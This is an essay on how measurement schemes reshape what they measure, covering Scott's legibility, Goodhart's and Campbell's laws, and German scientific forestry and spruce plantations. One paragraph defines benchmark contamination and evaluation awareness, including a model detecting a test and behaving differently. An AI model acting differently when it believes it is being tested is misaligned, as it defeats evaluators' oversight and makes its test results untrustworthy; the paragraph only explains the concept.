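# Legibility and simplification: how measurement schemes reshape the systems they measure

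## What legibility and simplification mean

Legibility is the degree to which a distant administrator can read a place, population or system from standard records. A tax clerk who has never visited a town can find a house there if the streets have names and the houses have numbers, but not if residents find their way by knowing whose barn is whose. The American political scientist James C. Scott introduced this sense of the word in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He began by asking why states so often treated nomads, hill farmers and vagrants as enemies, and came to think that officials wanted people settled because settled people are easier to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling.

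Officials of the early European states knew little about their subjects' land, harvests or wealth, and often could not identify a given person. They also lacked common units for expressing what they did know. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, so that the king could review the condition of his realm in an hour from his own office. Over the next two centuries governments introduced population registers, land surveys, uniform weights and measures, and a single official language for legal documents. Permanent surnames were among the early steps. Austrian legislation of 1787 required Jews to choose last names or have officials choose for them, Napoleon issued a similar decree in 1808, and Prussia made surnames a condition of Jewish emancipation.

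All of these records depend on simplification, which means recording only the few features that serve the measurer's purpose. A library catalogue lists a book's author, title and shelf, but not how good the book is. A measurement scheme is the whole set of categories, units, procedures and uses that turns a thing into comparable records. In a school, the categories are the subjects, the units are marks, the procedures are the exams and marking rules, and the use is deciding who moves up a year. The definition includes uses because people treat a number very differently when it has consequences.

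### What administrative facts have in common

At the end of his second chapter, Scott lists five characteristics of the facts that states collect. They cover only the parts of social life that interest officials. They are nearly always written, in words or numbers. They are typically static, so a register shows how things stood on the day a clerk filled it in. Most of them are aggregates, such as a literacy rate or the density of a road network. For most purposes they are also standardised, because officials can only average or compare cases measured on a common scale. The qualifiers "nearly always", "typically" and "most" are Scott's, and he needs them because there are exceptions. A population register, for example, lists named individuals and is as useful to a state as any average.

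Making such facts takes three steps. Someone sets a common unit or code, such as a hectare, an occupation or a size class of tree. Clerks then assign each case to a class and count the cases in each. Finally, they add up and cross-tabulate the counts, which can show something nobody knew before, such as how a city's tuberculosis patients divide by income and by district.

The second step discards detail. A man might mend nets in winter, work a cousin's field in June and sell eggs when he has them, but employment statistics record only whether he is gainfully employed. Scott grants that the people who compile these figures know the categories are partly arbitrary, and he warns against thinking them simple-minded. But once the categories are in use, everyone who works from the totals has to treat all the cases in a category as identical. Scott also borrows the historian Theodore Porter's point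 that a large organisation has reason to prefer a measure any clerk can repeat over a more accurate one that only an expert on the spot could make.

### Maps, and the power to make them true

Scott compares these records to maps. A city map that showed every pothole, traffic light and bush would be almost as large and complicated as the city, and nobody could find their way with it. Leaving something out of a map is a flaw only if the map's user needs it. By the same standard, a tax roll can leave out wildflowers, because a tax collector doesn't need to know about them.

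He also claims that a state can remake the territory to match the map. He attributes this power to the people who use the map and can enforce it, not to the map itself. Part of the power is legal. Courts ask for deeds and border guards ask for passports, so an error in a document can have a larger and longer-lasting effect than an unrecorded truth. When French officials insisted on French for wills, contracts and deeds, people in Brittany who spoke only Breton began to need a lawyer or notary to deal with the state at all.

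The other part is physical. German foresters, who supply his main example, replanted whole woods to suit their tables. French engineers planned canals and then railways as lines radiating from Paris. They ran the Strasbourg line straight across the plateau of Brie, away from the towns along the Marne, and because it didn't follow the terrain, it was ruinously expensive by English or German standards.

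The railway case also shows a weakness in the claim. The government wanted to move troops and revenue between Paris and the provinces, and lines radiating from the capital allowed this whether or not they made the provinces more legible. Legibility and control occur together in much of Scott's material, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the wish for a legible country. Scott also does not claim that the project ever succeeds completely. Errors, fraud, rivalry between departments and resistance from the people on the register all hinder it.

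### High modernism and metis

Ordinary record-keeping rarely ends in catastrophe. Scott argues that a full disaster requires four conditions at once. He is most critical of one of them, high modernism, his name for excessive confidence that planners can redesign society and nature on scientific principles. He calls it a faith that borrowed the prestige of science without its scepticism. Its followers tended to judge order by how things looked. A planner of this kind sees crooked streets on a map and concludes that the neighbourhood doesn't work, without asking the people who live there.

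That planner lacks metis, Scott's term, taken from Greek, for practical local knowledge that comes from experience and is hard to write down. Riding a bicycle takes this kind of knowledge, since no written instructions will get a beginner through the first attempt. A harbour pilot is a better example because the pilot's knowledge is tied to a place. A freighter captain can navigate any ocean, but near port hands the ship over to a pilot who knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic. The same pilot would be much less useful in the next harbour along the coast.

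Metis can take the form of a rule. According to one legend, Squanto, a Native American, told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac might give a date instead, such as 20 May, but a date that suits southern Connecticut does not suit Vermont. A cautious publisher will pick a late date, and the farmer will lose some growing time. The squirrel's-ear rule works wherever there are oaks and squirrels, because the planter looks at how far spring has advanced that year in that place. A botanist could restate the rule in terms of soil temperature, but few farmers would find that version easier to use.

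Formal systems depend on this kind of knowledge more than their designers admit. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow every regulation exactly and do nothing else, and work slows drastically. Workers at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, did this during a long dispute by returning to the engineers' procedures, which they knew were slower than the ones they had worked out on the job.

Scott says he does not admire local knowledge uncritically. He notes that it is often tied to monopoly and exclusion, and that farmers who experiment without proper controls will draw some false conclusions. He argues that a formal scheme cannot run on its own rules alone, which is easier to defend than the claim that local people know best.

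### The case for legibility

A government without common records still takes grain and soldiers, but it does so clumsily, through local intermediaries who have their own interests. A fair tax needs a common unit of land or income; without one, two neighbours with equal holdings each pay whatever the collector thinks he can get. Universal vaccination needs a list of who lives where. To find out which of two treatments works better, doctors need hospitals to record diagnoses and outcomes in the same terms.

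Scott himself argues much of this case. He says state simplifications are as vital to welfare and freedom as they are to a despot's designs. He points to the American disease-control centre in Atlanta, whose network of reporting hospitals first identified toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS, because such patterns are very hard to see from a single ward.

He compares it with a map that the statistics office of Amsterdam drew in May 1941, under German occupation, on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The office used compulsory registrations, the business registry and an unusually thorough population registry to compile it. The occupiers used the map, along with lists of residents, to round people up, and eventually deported sixty-five thousand. He observes that the same records could in principle have helped someone feed those families. A better record therefore lets its holder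 do more, but we can infer very little from its quality about how the holder will use it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the historians of statistics

Scott's officials change the world with laws and surveyors. In the 1970s an economist and a psychologist separately described how a measure can go wrong with much less force behind it. Both were concerned with proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of something that nobody can measure directly. Exam results, for example, are a proxy for how much pupils have learned.

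The economist was Charles Goodhart, later of the London School of Economics. His case closely resembled the use of a proxy. Central banks could measure inflation well enough but could not steer it directly, so in the early 1970s they began to steer the quantity of money instead. Each bank chose the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the ones the banks had chosen seemed to have broken down worst. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in his voice that circulates online without a byline, describes the original remark, made at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The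 bank's bibliography also credits one of its conference papers with the first reference to the law.

The evidence behind the remark was thin. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed these relationships anyway. Chance may also explain part of the pattern. When a bank picks the best-fitting of several series, some of that series' apparent stability is luck, so the bank should expect its fit to weaken the most even if nobody reacts to the target. *Goodhart's law* does give a mechanism: people have a reason to change their behaviour when the authorities change the controls. It adds that authorities who have announced a target like to show that they hit it, and may overlook manipulation to do so.

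The version most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Her wording is broader than the statement about money, and blunter because it omits "tends to". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, connects her version with examination performance. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the name now covers several distinct kinds of failure.

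The psychologist Donald Campbell studied how to evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Goodhart described a relationship that stops holding, but Campbell thought the activity itself also gets worse.

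His examples show the difference. In Chicago, the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people distrusted the votes and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. In some police departments, where superiors judged the force by the share of crimes it solved, officers made the statistic less accurate by leaving complaints unrecorded. They also distorted the justice process itself by rewarding burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Campbell called this evidence mostly anecdotal. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that Campbell and Goodhart reached the idea independently and that Campbell did so first. Campbell had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May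 1974.

Historians of statistics asked instead how people came to trust such numbers. Porter argued that officials turn to strict quantitative rules largely when outsiders distrust their judgement. The French statistician Alain Desrosières traced how administrators agreed on conventions for counting unlike cases as equivalent, and stressed that the resulting categories become real enough once institutions act on them.

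### Four routes from a measure to its object

Measuring something can change it in at least four ways. People with power over it rebuild it to fit the record, as when a council renumbers a street because its database can't store "12½". People who know they are being measured change their behaviour, as when drivers brake before a speed camera. People put their effort into whatever counts towards the score, as when call centre staff who are timed keep calls short and leave problems unsolved. Selection favours whatever scores well, even if nobody changes their behaviour, as when an employer who hires on interviews ends up with a staff of good talkers.

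Reactivity is a change in people or systems caused by measuring them. It may be welcome, as when a council installs a speed camera to make drivers slow down. Gaming means raising a measured value without improving what the measure stands for, as when an employee jiggles a mouse so that monitoring software records activity. Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. If a class drilled on old papers gains ten points on the usual exam but two on an unfamiliar exam of the same subject and difficulty, most of the gain is inflation, even if the teacher meant no harm.

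Developers of artificial intelligence have the same problems under other names. They compare their systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model, the trained program at the core of such a system, learns from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public internet. That text may include a benchmark's questions or answers, which is called contamination and can happen without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Reactivity occurs only if the model then behaves differently, which testers have to establish separately.

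## How German foresters measured the forest and then replanted it to fit

Scientific forestry began in the German states in the second half of the eighteenth century, when officials learned to estimate the wood in a forest without counting every tree and to plan felling a century ahead. Before coal, people needed wood to heat their homes, smelt iron and make glass, and princes drew a large part of their income from forests. The Seven Years' War (1756–63) ruined many of these forests. A few years later, surveyors in the Palatinate reported that in places the trees stood so far apart that a bird could hardly fly from one to the next.

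The historian Henry Lowood describes the officials' work in "The Calculating Forester", a chapter of Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider's *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990), and Scott drew on it for his account. Many of these officials had studied cameral science, the university course in managing a prince's finances and estates, which included mathematics. They genuinely feared that wood would run out, but the fear also gave them authority. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, note that foresters' histories often present scientific forestry as the necessary outcome of over-exploitation.

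### Equal plots

Some foresters in Hesse and Saxony already had a simple way to avoid cutting too much. They decided how many years the main tree species should grow, divided the forest into that many plots, and cut one plot a year. If the trees needed thirty years, the first of the thirty plots had grown back by the time the woodcutters finished the last. The method relied on equal areas yielding equal amounts of wood.

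Plots of equal area gave similar enough yields in coppice, where woodcutters take young shoots from old stumps and the stumps sprout again. Equal plots worked badly for tall timber, because the difference in yield between good and poor plots grows the longer the trees stand. German woods also lay on uneven ground, and foresters often judged their area by eye. Some foresters made the plots on poor soil larger, which helped a little.

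The method also gave a treasurer only the area that woodcutters would clear next year, when he needed to know how much firewood and lumber he could sell. If a storm flattened part of the forest, the forester had no rule for adjusting later harvests.

### Beckmann's nails

Around 1760 Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, began to campaign for measuring wood instead of land. He gave his assistants birch nails in several colours, one for each size of tree. They walked side by side, a few yards apart, all looking to the same side. The man nearest each tree judged its size by eye and marked it with a nail of the matching colour. In the evening they counted the nails they had left. If a man set out with 500 red nails and came back with 180, he had marked 320 trees of that size. If such a tree usually gave half a cord of wood, those trees held 160 cords.

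Scott says this count covered five sizes of tree on a carefully surveyed sample plot, and that foresters then used it to calculate the contents of the whole forest. Lowood describes the men walking through the forest and doesn't mention a plot. The difference matters because a sample plot may be unlike the rest of the forest, which adds a source of error. Foresters knew about sample areas by 1739, so Scott's version is possible. But Lowood associates sampling with a later generation, who gave up Beckmann's tree-by-tree approach.

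### The standard tree

Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor who later ran the forest department at Ilmenau, brought in geometry. He treated a tree as a cone, whose volume is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{3}\pi r^2 h$$

where *r* is the radius at the base and *h* the height. A tree 60 centimetres across and 30 metres tall then holds about 2.8 cubic metres. A tree half as thick and just as tall holds about 0.7, a quarter as much. Foresters commonly set a tree's value in proportion to its diameter, so they would have priced the thin tree at half the thick one, twice what its wood justified. Not everyone wanted such precision. Heinrich Wilhelm Döbel, who wrote an influential gamekeepers' manual, had objected that "you don't measure wood like you do gold".

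Foresters measured firewood by the stacked cord, which included the air between the logs. Oettelt had a measured cord chopped into small pieces, added up their volumes, and found that 14 to 18 of its roughly 110 cubic feet were empty space. Carl Wilhelm Hennert filled a box with wood, poured in water, and subtracted the water's volume from the box's to get the volume of the wood. By 1812 Johann Hossfeld was doing the same with sand. The correction mattered because a forester who ignored the gaps would repeat the same error in every cord he forecast.

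The foresters compiled these measurements into what they called experience tables. For a sixty-year-old pine on good soil, a user could look up its height and circumference and read off how much wood it contained. The tree in the table was the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, a composite of measurements and geometry. The tables generally ignored differences between regions. By the late 1780s some foresters also had yield tables, which showed how much wood a stand (a patch of trees managed together) contained at successive ages. Foresters could use these to forecast future amounts of wood as well as to estimate the current amount.

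Heinrich Cotta, who ran a forestry school and wrote the clearest textbook of the period, distrusted treating trees as cones. Real trees have branches and bends, and he thought the only sure way to measure one was to cut it up. He still relied on the tables, and wanted his assistants to learn them well enough to know a tree's entry at a glance. Beckmann's men had also judged by eye, but Cotta's matched each tree to a printed type. In the system of Georg Ludwig Hartig, later head of the Prussian forests, the chief assessor set the principles, recorded the results and watched for mistakes, but left the counting to his staff.

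### From sample to revenue

Foresters then calculated the wood in the whole forest from the sample plot. If a two-hectare plot held 800 cubic metres of wood, or 400 per hectare, a forest of 1,000 hectares would hold 400,000. At two thalers a cubic metre, that wood would be worth 800,000 thalers. Cotta's method worked up in this way from the tree to the stand to the forest, with a growth rate at each level, and the final figures went into the prince's budget. It treated the standing forest as capital and each year's yield as interest.

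Hossfeld defended the shortcut because it saved time. One man might need several years to count every tree in a forest, while a mathematician could derive a useful formula from a dozen or so careful observations. Cotta added that individual differences cancel out in the total, which is true of random differences. But if a forester chooses plots on soil 10 per cent better than average, his estimate for the 1,000 hectares will be 10 per cent too high, and measuring more plots chosen the same way won't reveal the mistake.

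*The National Forest Inventory in Germany* (Kleinn, Kändler and colleagues, 2020) confirms that foresters used "representative" plots for a long time without a rigorous statistical basis. It also reports that Bavaria's first statistical inventory, in 1970–71, put the standing wood at 292 cubic metres per hectare, more than twice the official average for West Germany at the time. Bavaria's forests are denser than the country's as a whole, but in 2012 the difference was only about 18 per cent. The regular management records covered only state forests, and the measurements in them came only from older stands. Generations of careful local assessment had not produced a reliable total, even in the country that invented scientific forestry.

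When the German Empire began asking about land use in 1878, farmland was taxed much more heavily than forest. Kleinn and colleagues cite a suspicion that farmers therefore misreported some of their fields as forest.

### The normal forest

An inventory covers only the wood standing today. Hartig wanted a forest to "always deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood", which required deciding what would be standing in a hundred years, so foresters began to plan the forest as well as describe it.

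The foresters' ideal was the normal forest, in which every age class covers an equal area. In a 100-hectare forest with a rotation (the time from planting to felling) of 100 years, one hectare has one-year-old trees, the next has two-year-olds, and so on up to 100. Each year the forester fells the oldest hectare and replants it. By the next year, another hectare has reached 100, so he can repeat this indefinitely.

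If each of the 100 hectares adds 5 cubic metres a year, the forest grows by 500 cubic metres a year, exactly the amount in the hectare ready for felling. The annual harvest therefore equals the annual growth. The total stock is about 25,000 cubic metres, half of what the forest would hold if every hectare were mature. Oettelt had already used this shortcut to value a forest, multiplying the price of a mature acre by half the acreage.

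Few real forests started out in this condition. Suppose 60 of the 100 hectares carry 80-year-old trees and the other 40 carry 20-year-olds. A forester who cuts one hectare a year, oldest first, will fell the last of the old trees when they are about 140. He must then start on the younger group when they are only 80. He loses some growth by cutting some trees too early and others too late, but after a century he has a normal forest.

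Mixed woodland of uneven age is harder to fit into the table because no single row describes it. One hectare might hold a 150-year-old oak, some 40-year-old birches and many beech seedlings. If the average age were 50, foresters would schedule the hectare for felling in 50 years, although the oak is ready now and the birches will be past their best by then.

A mixed forest can still give a steady supply of wood. If 100 hectares grow by 500 cubic metres a year, a forester can take that much each year by picking mature trees here and there. But he has to walk the whole forest to choose them, and his superiors can't check his choices from a map. In an even-aged forest divided into numbered plots, they can easily check whether he has cleared plot 37. The even-aged forest was therefore easier to administer, whether or not it grew more wood.

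### What interest does to the choice of trees

A normal forest could consist entirely of oak rather than conifers, with 140 plots instead of 100. To choose between oak and spruce, a forester needs another aim, such as producing the most wood or the most money. If he chooses money, he has to decide how to value income that arrives after his death.

In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann published a formula for the value of bare forest land. Leaving out thinnings and yearly running costs, it is

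$$B = \frac{A - c(1+i)^T}{(1+i)^T - 1}$$

where *B* is the value of a hectare today, *A* the income from the final felling, *c* the cost of planting, *T* the rotation in years and *i* the interest rate. The top line is the profit from one rotation after charging interest on the planting cost. Dividing by the bottom line turns an endless series of such profits, one every *T* years, into a single sum today.

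The table below applies the formula to three choices for the same hectare. The prices are invented, and planting costs 100 in every case.

| Crop | Felling age | Income at felling | Average yearly profit, no interest | Land value at 1% | Land value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 140 | 12,000 | 85 | 3,831 | 93 |
| Spruce | 80 | 4,000 | 49 | 3,105 | 305 |
| Spruce | 60 | 2,500 | 40 | 2,839 | 391 |

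Without interest, oak earns the most per year and spruce felled at 60 years earns the least. At 3 per cent the order reverses, and the owner does best to plant spruce and fell it at 60, even though waiting until 80 would bring in more per year on average. At 1 per cent oak comes first again. The trees and the inventory are the same in each case, so only the interest rate changes the ranking.

This lets us distinguish two influences that Scott's account tends to combine, though a forester could adopt either without the other. The area table favours stands of a single age, and interest favours fast growth and early felling.

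The dates suggest that discounting did not start the move to conifers. Frederick the Great had settled on a 70-year rotation for Prussia's state pine forests in 1770, and Hartig aimed for the greatest constant volume of wood, which involved no interest rate. Foresters had made some calculations with compound interest since the 1760s, but Faustmann's formula came after much of the replanting had begun, when it could be used to justify a choice many foresters had already made. Spruce was also attractive because it was hardy, grew quickly and gave valuable wood. According to Scott, foresters first planted it to restore worn-out mixed woods. The first crop was so profitable that few of them went back to mixed woods.

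### How the woods came to resemble the table

Foresters then cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Lowood writes that this eventually "transformed the *Normalbaum* from abstraction to reality". A table of standard trees is most accurate when the trees are alike, so each replanted stand made the tables more accurate.

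Some of the uniformity came from the need for simple instructions. In 1808 Hartig issued eight general rules for renewing a wood from its own seed, which left little to the judgement of poorly schooled under-foresters. The rules suited beech, but foresters also applied them to other species, and woods of one species and one age became the ideal.

Lowood relies mainly on the foresters' manuals, which are better evidence of what foresters intended than of how much land they changed. His one example of a transformed forest is one that Cotta used to illustrate his method, where the plan turned an irregular patchwork into a chessboard pattern over several decades. This pattern let foresters time the felling so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the wind. Scott makes the broader claim that managers applied these principles as strictly as they could to most large German forests during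 the nineteenth century. Woods that had been about three-quarters broadleaf became largely spruce and pine. He adds that storms, insects, fires, steep ground and local people's continued use of the woods prevented the plan from being fully carried out.

Only some of the earlier woods were the diverse old growth Scott describes. He also reports that felling had badly degraded many of them, and planters in northern Germany put conifers on waste ground and on coppice fit only for firewood, both much poorer than an ancient forest.

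Tidiness became a standard in itself. Inspectors judged a forest by its neat appearance, and a guard whose section looked untidy could expect trouble.

### What the state gained and what villagers lost

The planted forests did much of what their designers wanted, and even Scott, a critic of the scheme, calls its early results a resounding success. The domestic wood supply stopped falling, income from the land rose, and foresters could fell and replant sooner. Logs of similar size were easier to forecast and to sell. A crew with little experience could plant, clear and fell by following a few written rules. Because the trees were the same age and species, foresters could also isolate the effect of fertiliser or weeding much more easily than in a mixed wood. These gains lasted through the first crop, which might take eighty years to mature. Growth declined in some later plantings, for reasons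 that foresters still dispute.

It is harder to say how much the tables contributed to the recovery. Hölzl and Oosthoek report that forest cover in the German states stopped shrinking and began to grow earlier than in Britain or the Netherlands, which set up state forestry late. This fits the foresters' account, but Hölzl and Oosthoek also observe that such recoveries generally coincide with industrialisation and the growth of towns, and coal reduced the demand for firewood regardless of what the foresters did.

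Villagers had used the forest for much more than timber. They grazed animals there and fattened pigs on acorns. They cut leaves for fodder and branches for fencing and kindling, and gathered fruit, resin and medicinal plants. A dense spruce plantation supplies very little of this. Scott calls the change a disaster for the peasants, though he gives no figures for what they lost. These would be hard to compile, because the forest accounts recorded the value of timber and generally left out uses such as kindling and grazing.

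Villagers lost legal rights as well as plants. Many held customary rights to graze animals or gather wood on land that belonged to someone else, and foresters saw these rights as an obstacle to management. Laws passed in Bavaria in 1805 and Prussia in 1821 let owners end such rights by compensating the holders, at first usually with a piece of the forest. A household that received land could no longer graze its cow throughout the wood. Many villagers still grazed animals, took firewood and made charcoal in the new plantations, and the forests were too large for the guards to stop them.

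### German forestry abroad

Other countries took up the method through schools and hired experts. Louis XIV's minister Colbert drew up a plan to reform France's forests in 1669, and state forests there had annual cutting areas. But Lowood finds that scientific management took hold only in the 1820s, when the French imported it from Germany. The forestry school at Nancy taught a German-style curriculum, and its students included Gifford Pinchot, who later headed the American forest service.

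Britain turned to a German, Dietrich Brandis, to manage the forests of India and Burma. In the 1860s he estimated how much teak Burma had by measuring strips that ran across the whole region, a method that Kleinn and colleagues count among the forerunners of the national forest inventory. In 1885, committees of the British Parliament were still debating whether to copy the German forestry schools at home. By the end of the century, some German foresters, including Karl Gayer, were calling for a return to mixed woods.

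## Whether the planted forests failed, and whether measurement was to blame

Foresters who wanted mixed woods back believed that pure conifers wore out the soil. Scott agrees, and reports that many pure spruce stands grew excellently in the first generation but declined in the second. Over two or three generations, he says, they dropped by one or two site classes, a production loss of 20 to 30 per cent. He also argues that storms and insects could destroy the simplified forest more easily than a mixed one.

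Slow growth and sudden loss are different failures, and we can infer little about one from evidence of the other, because a stand can grow quickly for 79 years and blow down in the eightieth.

### Where the 20 to 30 per cent comes from

Scott took the figure from Chris Maser's *The Redesigned Forest*, a book critical of modern forestry. Maser was quoting *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), a 52-page survey by Richard Plochmann, a forester at the University of Munich. Plochmann calls the drop "a well known and frequently observed fact". The passage Scott reproduces, partly in an endnote, explains why growth should fall but cites no plot, measurement or earlier study. Scott says he confirmed the pattern with David Smith, a forestry professor at Yale, which adds a second expert's opinion but no data.

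Plochmann's explanation starts with spruce roots, which are normally shallow. On former broadleaf land, the first generation of spruce could follow the deep channels left by the old trees' roots and feed on the mild humus from their leaves. By the second generation, the soil had become more compact and the roots stayed near the surface. Spruce needles rot slowly, so a layer of acidic raw humus built up. Its acids leached the soil and harmed the small creatures that break down litter, which slowed the rotting further. If this is right, the loss should be greatest where spruce replaced broadleaf trees, because heaths and waste ground had little stored fertility to use up.

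A site class grades the ground, though Scott mistakenly explains it as a grade of timber quality. A forester measures a stand's height at a given age and looks up the class in a yield table, usually on a scale from I (best) to V. A drop in class means trees on the same ground are now shorter at the same age. Because height is a proxy for the soil, anything else that stunts the trees, such as unsuitable seed or a run of dry summers, can also lower the class.

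The dates make a claim about three generations hard to support. *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason, 1969) records him saying that German foresters grew spruce and pine for about 80 to 120 years. A stand planted in 1800 and felled every 80 years would have begun its third generation in 1960, eight years before he published the figure. Only very early plantations, or ones with short rotations, could have shown the effect by then. Scott himself says in a note that three rotations might take two hundred years to observe, and that the results of the third are not yet known for most contemporary forests.

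Plochmann did not oppose every pure stand either. Scott quotes his warning that trees weaken when foresters plant them in pure stands outside their natural habitat. In the 1969 interview, however, he recommended large pure stands of Douglas fir, a North American species. German foresters had tried it in small groups among beech and spruce, in case of some unknown disease. The Douglas firs grew well above their neighbours and blew down in storms. He thought Japanese larch, by contrast, needed beech around it to protect the soil.

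### Comparing one generation with the next

The best test of Plochmann's claim would be to measure a spruce stand, fell it, replant the same spot with similar seed, and measure again at the same age. Few institutions have kept records long enough to do this. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, the British forester Julian Evans traces the alarm about spruce to 1923, when a forester named Wiedemann reported that large areas of second- and third-generation spruce were growing poorly in Saxony. Wiedemann's title places the trouble at the middle and lower elevations of the state forests. Different researchers blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture or intensive management. Evans concludes that much of the problem came from planting spruce on sites that didn't suit it.

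Plochmann may have had Saxony in mind, though the quoted passage doesn't mention it. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that later investigations have not confirmed an extensive problem. It also warns that the older data may over-represent bad sites. People mostly compared generations of trees after someone had noticed poor growth, which would make decline look more common than it was.

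Other species have better records. In Swaziland, researchers measured the second and third generations of a pine on the same plots. Managers grew it as a pure crop and felled it in large clearings every 15 to 17 years. On the granite soils that cover most of the forest, the third generation held 326 cubic metres of wood per hectare at about 14 years old, against 294 for the second. Some of the third-generation trees were probably of better stock, which could have hidden a small decline, but that generation had also grown through a severe drought. On a phosphate-poor soil covering about 13 per cent of the forest, growth fell between the first and second generations and then held steady.

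By the end of the 1960s, South Australia's second crop of radiata pine was growing about 30 per cent more slowly than the first, a loss as large as the one Plochmann gives for spruce. Researchers found that managers were burning the debris after felling, which destroyed organic matter, and were letting grass invade the replanted ground. Once managers corrected this and used better seedlings, the second and third crops outgrew the first, although the plantations were still pure pine. Chinese fir has done worse. Reports from China put the second generation about 10 per cent below the first, and the third up to 40 per cent below the second. Workers there commonly remove the whole tree and all the litter.

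Each of these plantations had a single species, so monoculture alone can't explain why some declined and others didn't. The original soil and the way crews treated the ground seem to matter more. This is only indirect evidence about Saxon spruce. Three generations of Swazi pine take about fifty years, which is less than one generation of spruce, and slow changes in the soil might not show up in that time.

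### Faster growth since 1960

Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, found that German spruce stands of a given age have grown faster over time. Such stands should have grown more slowly if pure spruce had been exhausting the soil on a large scale. The study used 36 spruce plots and 22 beech plots, each with trees of a single species and age, some of which foresters had measured repeatedly since the 1870s. Its statistical model separates the effect of a stand's age from that of the calendar year. At the age of 75, spruce stands were adding wood 10 per cent faster in 2000 than in 1960, and beech stands 30 per cent faster. The spruce estimate involves some extrapolation, because the model used spruce stands only up to the age of 60.

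This doesn't refute Scott, because growing conditions improved over the same period. Germany warmed by about 1 °C during the twentieth century. At the four weather stations in the study, the growing season lengthened by 22 days over 110 years. Nitrogen from the air, which acts as a fertiliser, rose in Central Europe from about 2.5 kilograms per hectare a year in 1900 to more than 9 a century later. The FAO review adds that villagers stopped raking up fallen leaves and needles, which had removed nutrients from the soil. Some of the extra growth may therefore be recovery from how people used the woods before and alongside scientific forestry.

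Evans (2000), in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, asks whether better breeding, fertiliser and rising carbon dioxide might "disguise evidence of genuine site degradation". We can work out how large the disguise would have to be. Suppose spruce lost 20 per cent of its growth to poorer soil over the period but still ended up growing 10 per cent faster. Better conditions must then have raised its growth by 37.5 per cent, since

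$$0.80 \times 1.375 = 1.10$$

To hide a 30 per cent loss, they would have had to raise it by about 57 per cent. The first figure is not absurd, given that beech gained 30 per cent.

Beech gained 30 per cent and spruce only 10 per cent, but beech may respond better to the new conditions, which is how Pretzsch and colleagues interpret the difference. Soil could also explain it, because beech leaves make milder humus. If spruce should have gained as much as beech, it fell about 15 per cent short. In the researchers' computer simulation, the recent climate alone reduced the amount of standing wood, especially in spruce. The simulated stands matched the faster growth of the real ones only when the simulation included the changes in carbon dioxide and nitrogen. If the gain required extra nitrogen, that nitrogen could also have been making up for poorer soil.

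The study has two further limits as a test of Scott. Some plots carried a second stand on the same spot, but the model doesn't estimate how second-generation stands differ from first-generation ones. The researchers also excluded plots and records affected by storms or bark beetles, which was sensible for a study of growth but removed the cases that bear on whether planted forests are fragile.

The results make it hard to argue that German spruce in general was visibly declining by 2000. They also show that the yield tables had become inaccurate, with growth and standing wood after 1960 exceeding the tables' ranges by 50 to 100 per cent. Foresters had replanted the woods to suit their tables, and then the climate and the air changed. A forester who still thinned his stands by the old figures could remove too many trees and waste some of the growth.

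### The word Waldsterben

Scott writes that *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered German as a term for the worst cases of exhausted plantations. He gives no source for this and misdescribes the word's history. *Waldsterben* became widely known in the early 1980s, more than a decade after Plochmann published, when scientists and journalists feared that acid rain from power stations and other pollution was killing Germany's forests. The reported damage also affected silver fir and beech, many of them in woods very different from spruce plantations.

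There was no general dieback of the forests. Pretzsch and colleagues suggest that acid rain seriously affected only limited areas, such as the tops of the Ore Mountains and the Bavarian Forest, and rarely reached their lowland plots. Growth on those plots rose during the worst years of pollution.

Planting spruce may have made the pollution damage worse in places. Spruce keeps its needles all winter, so it catches more pollutants than a bare beech does, and its litter makes the soil more acidic. Even so, the plantations would only have contributed to damage that smokestack emissions began, so *Waldsterben* is poor evidence that simplified forests deteriorate on their own.

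### The spruce losses since 2018

The best evidence that planted spruce is fragile came twenty years after Scott's book, with a series of hot, dry summers that began in 2018. According to the 2022 national forest inventory, the volume of spruce had fallen by 220 million cubic metres since 2017, or 18.2 per cent, to just under a billion. This net figure accounts for new growth, trees that died and trees that crews felled. Crews felled many infested spruces early to save the timber and slow the beetles.

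Drought hit every species, but it also made spruce more vulnerable to bark beetles. A healthy spruce floods the beetle's tunnel with resin, and a tree short of water produces less of it. The beetles breed under the bark, where their larvae cut off the tree's flow of sugar, and in a warm year they can raise an extra brood. But outbreaks don't require a plantation. In the 1990s, beetles killed large areas of mountain spruce in the Bavarian Forest National Park, well within the tree's natural range.

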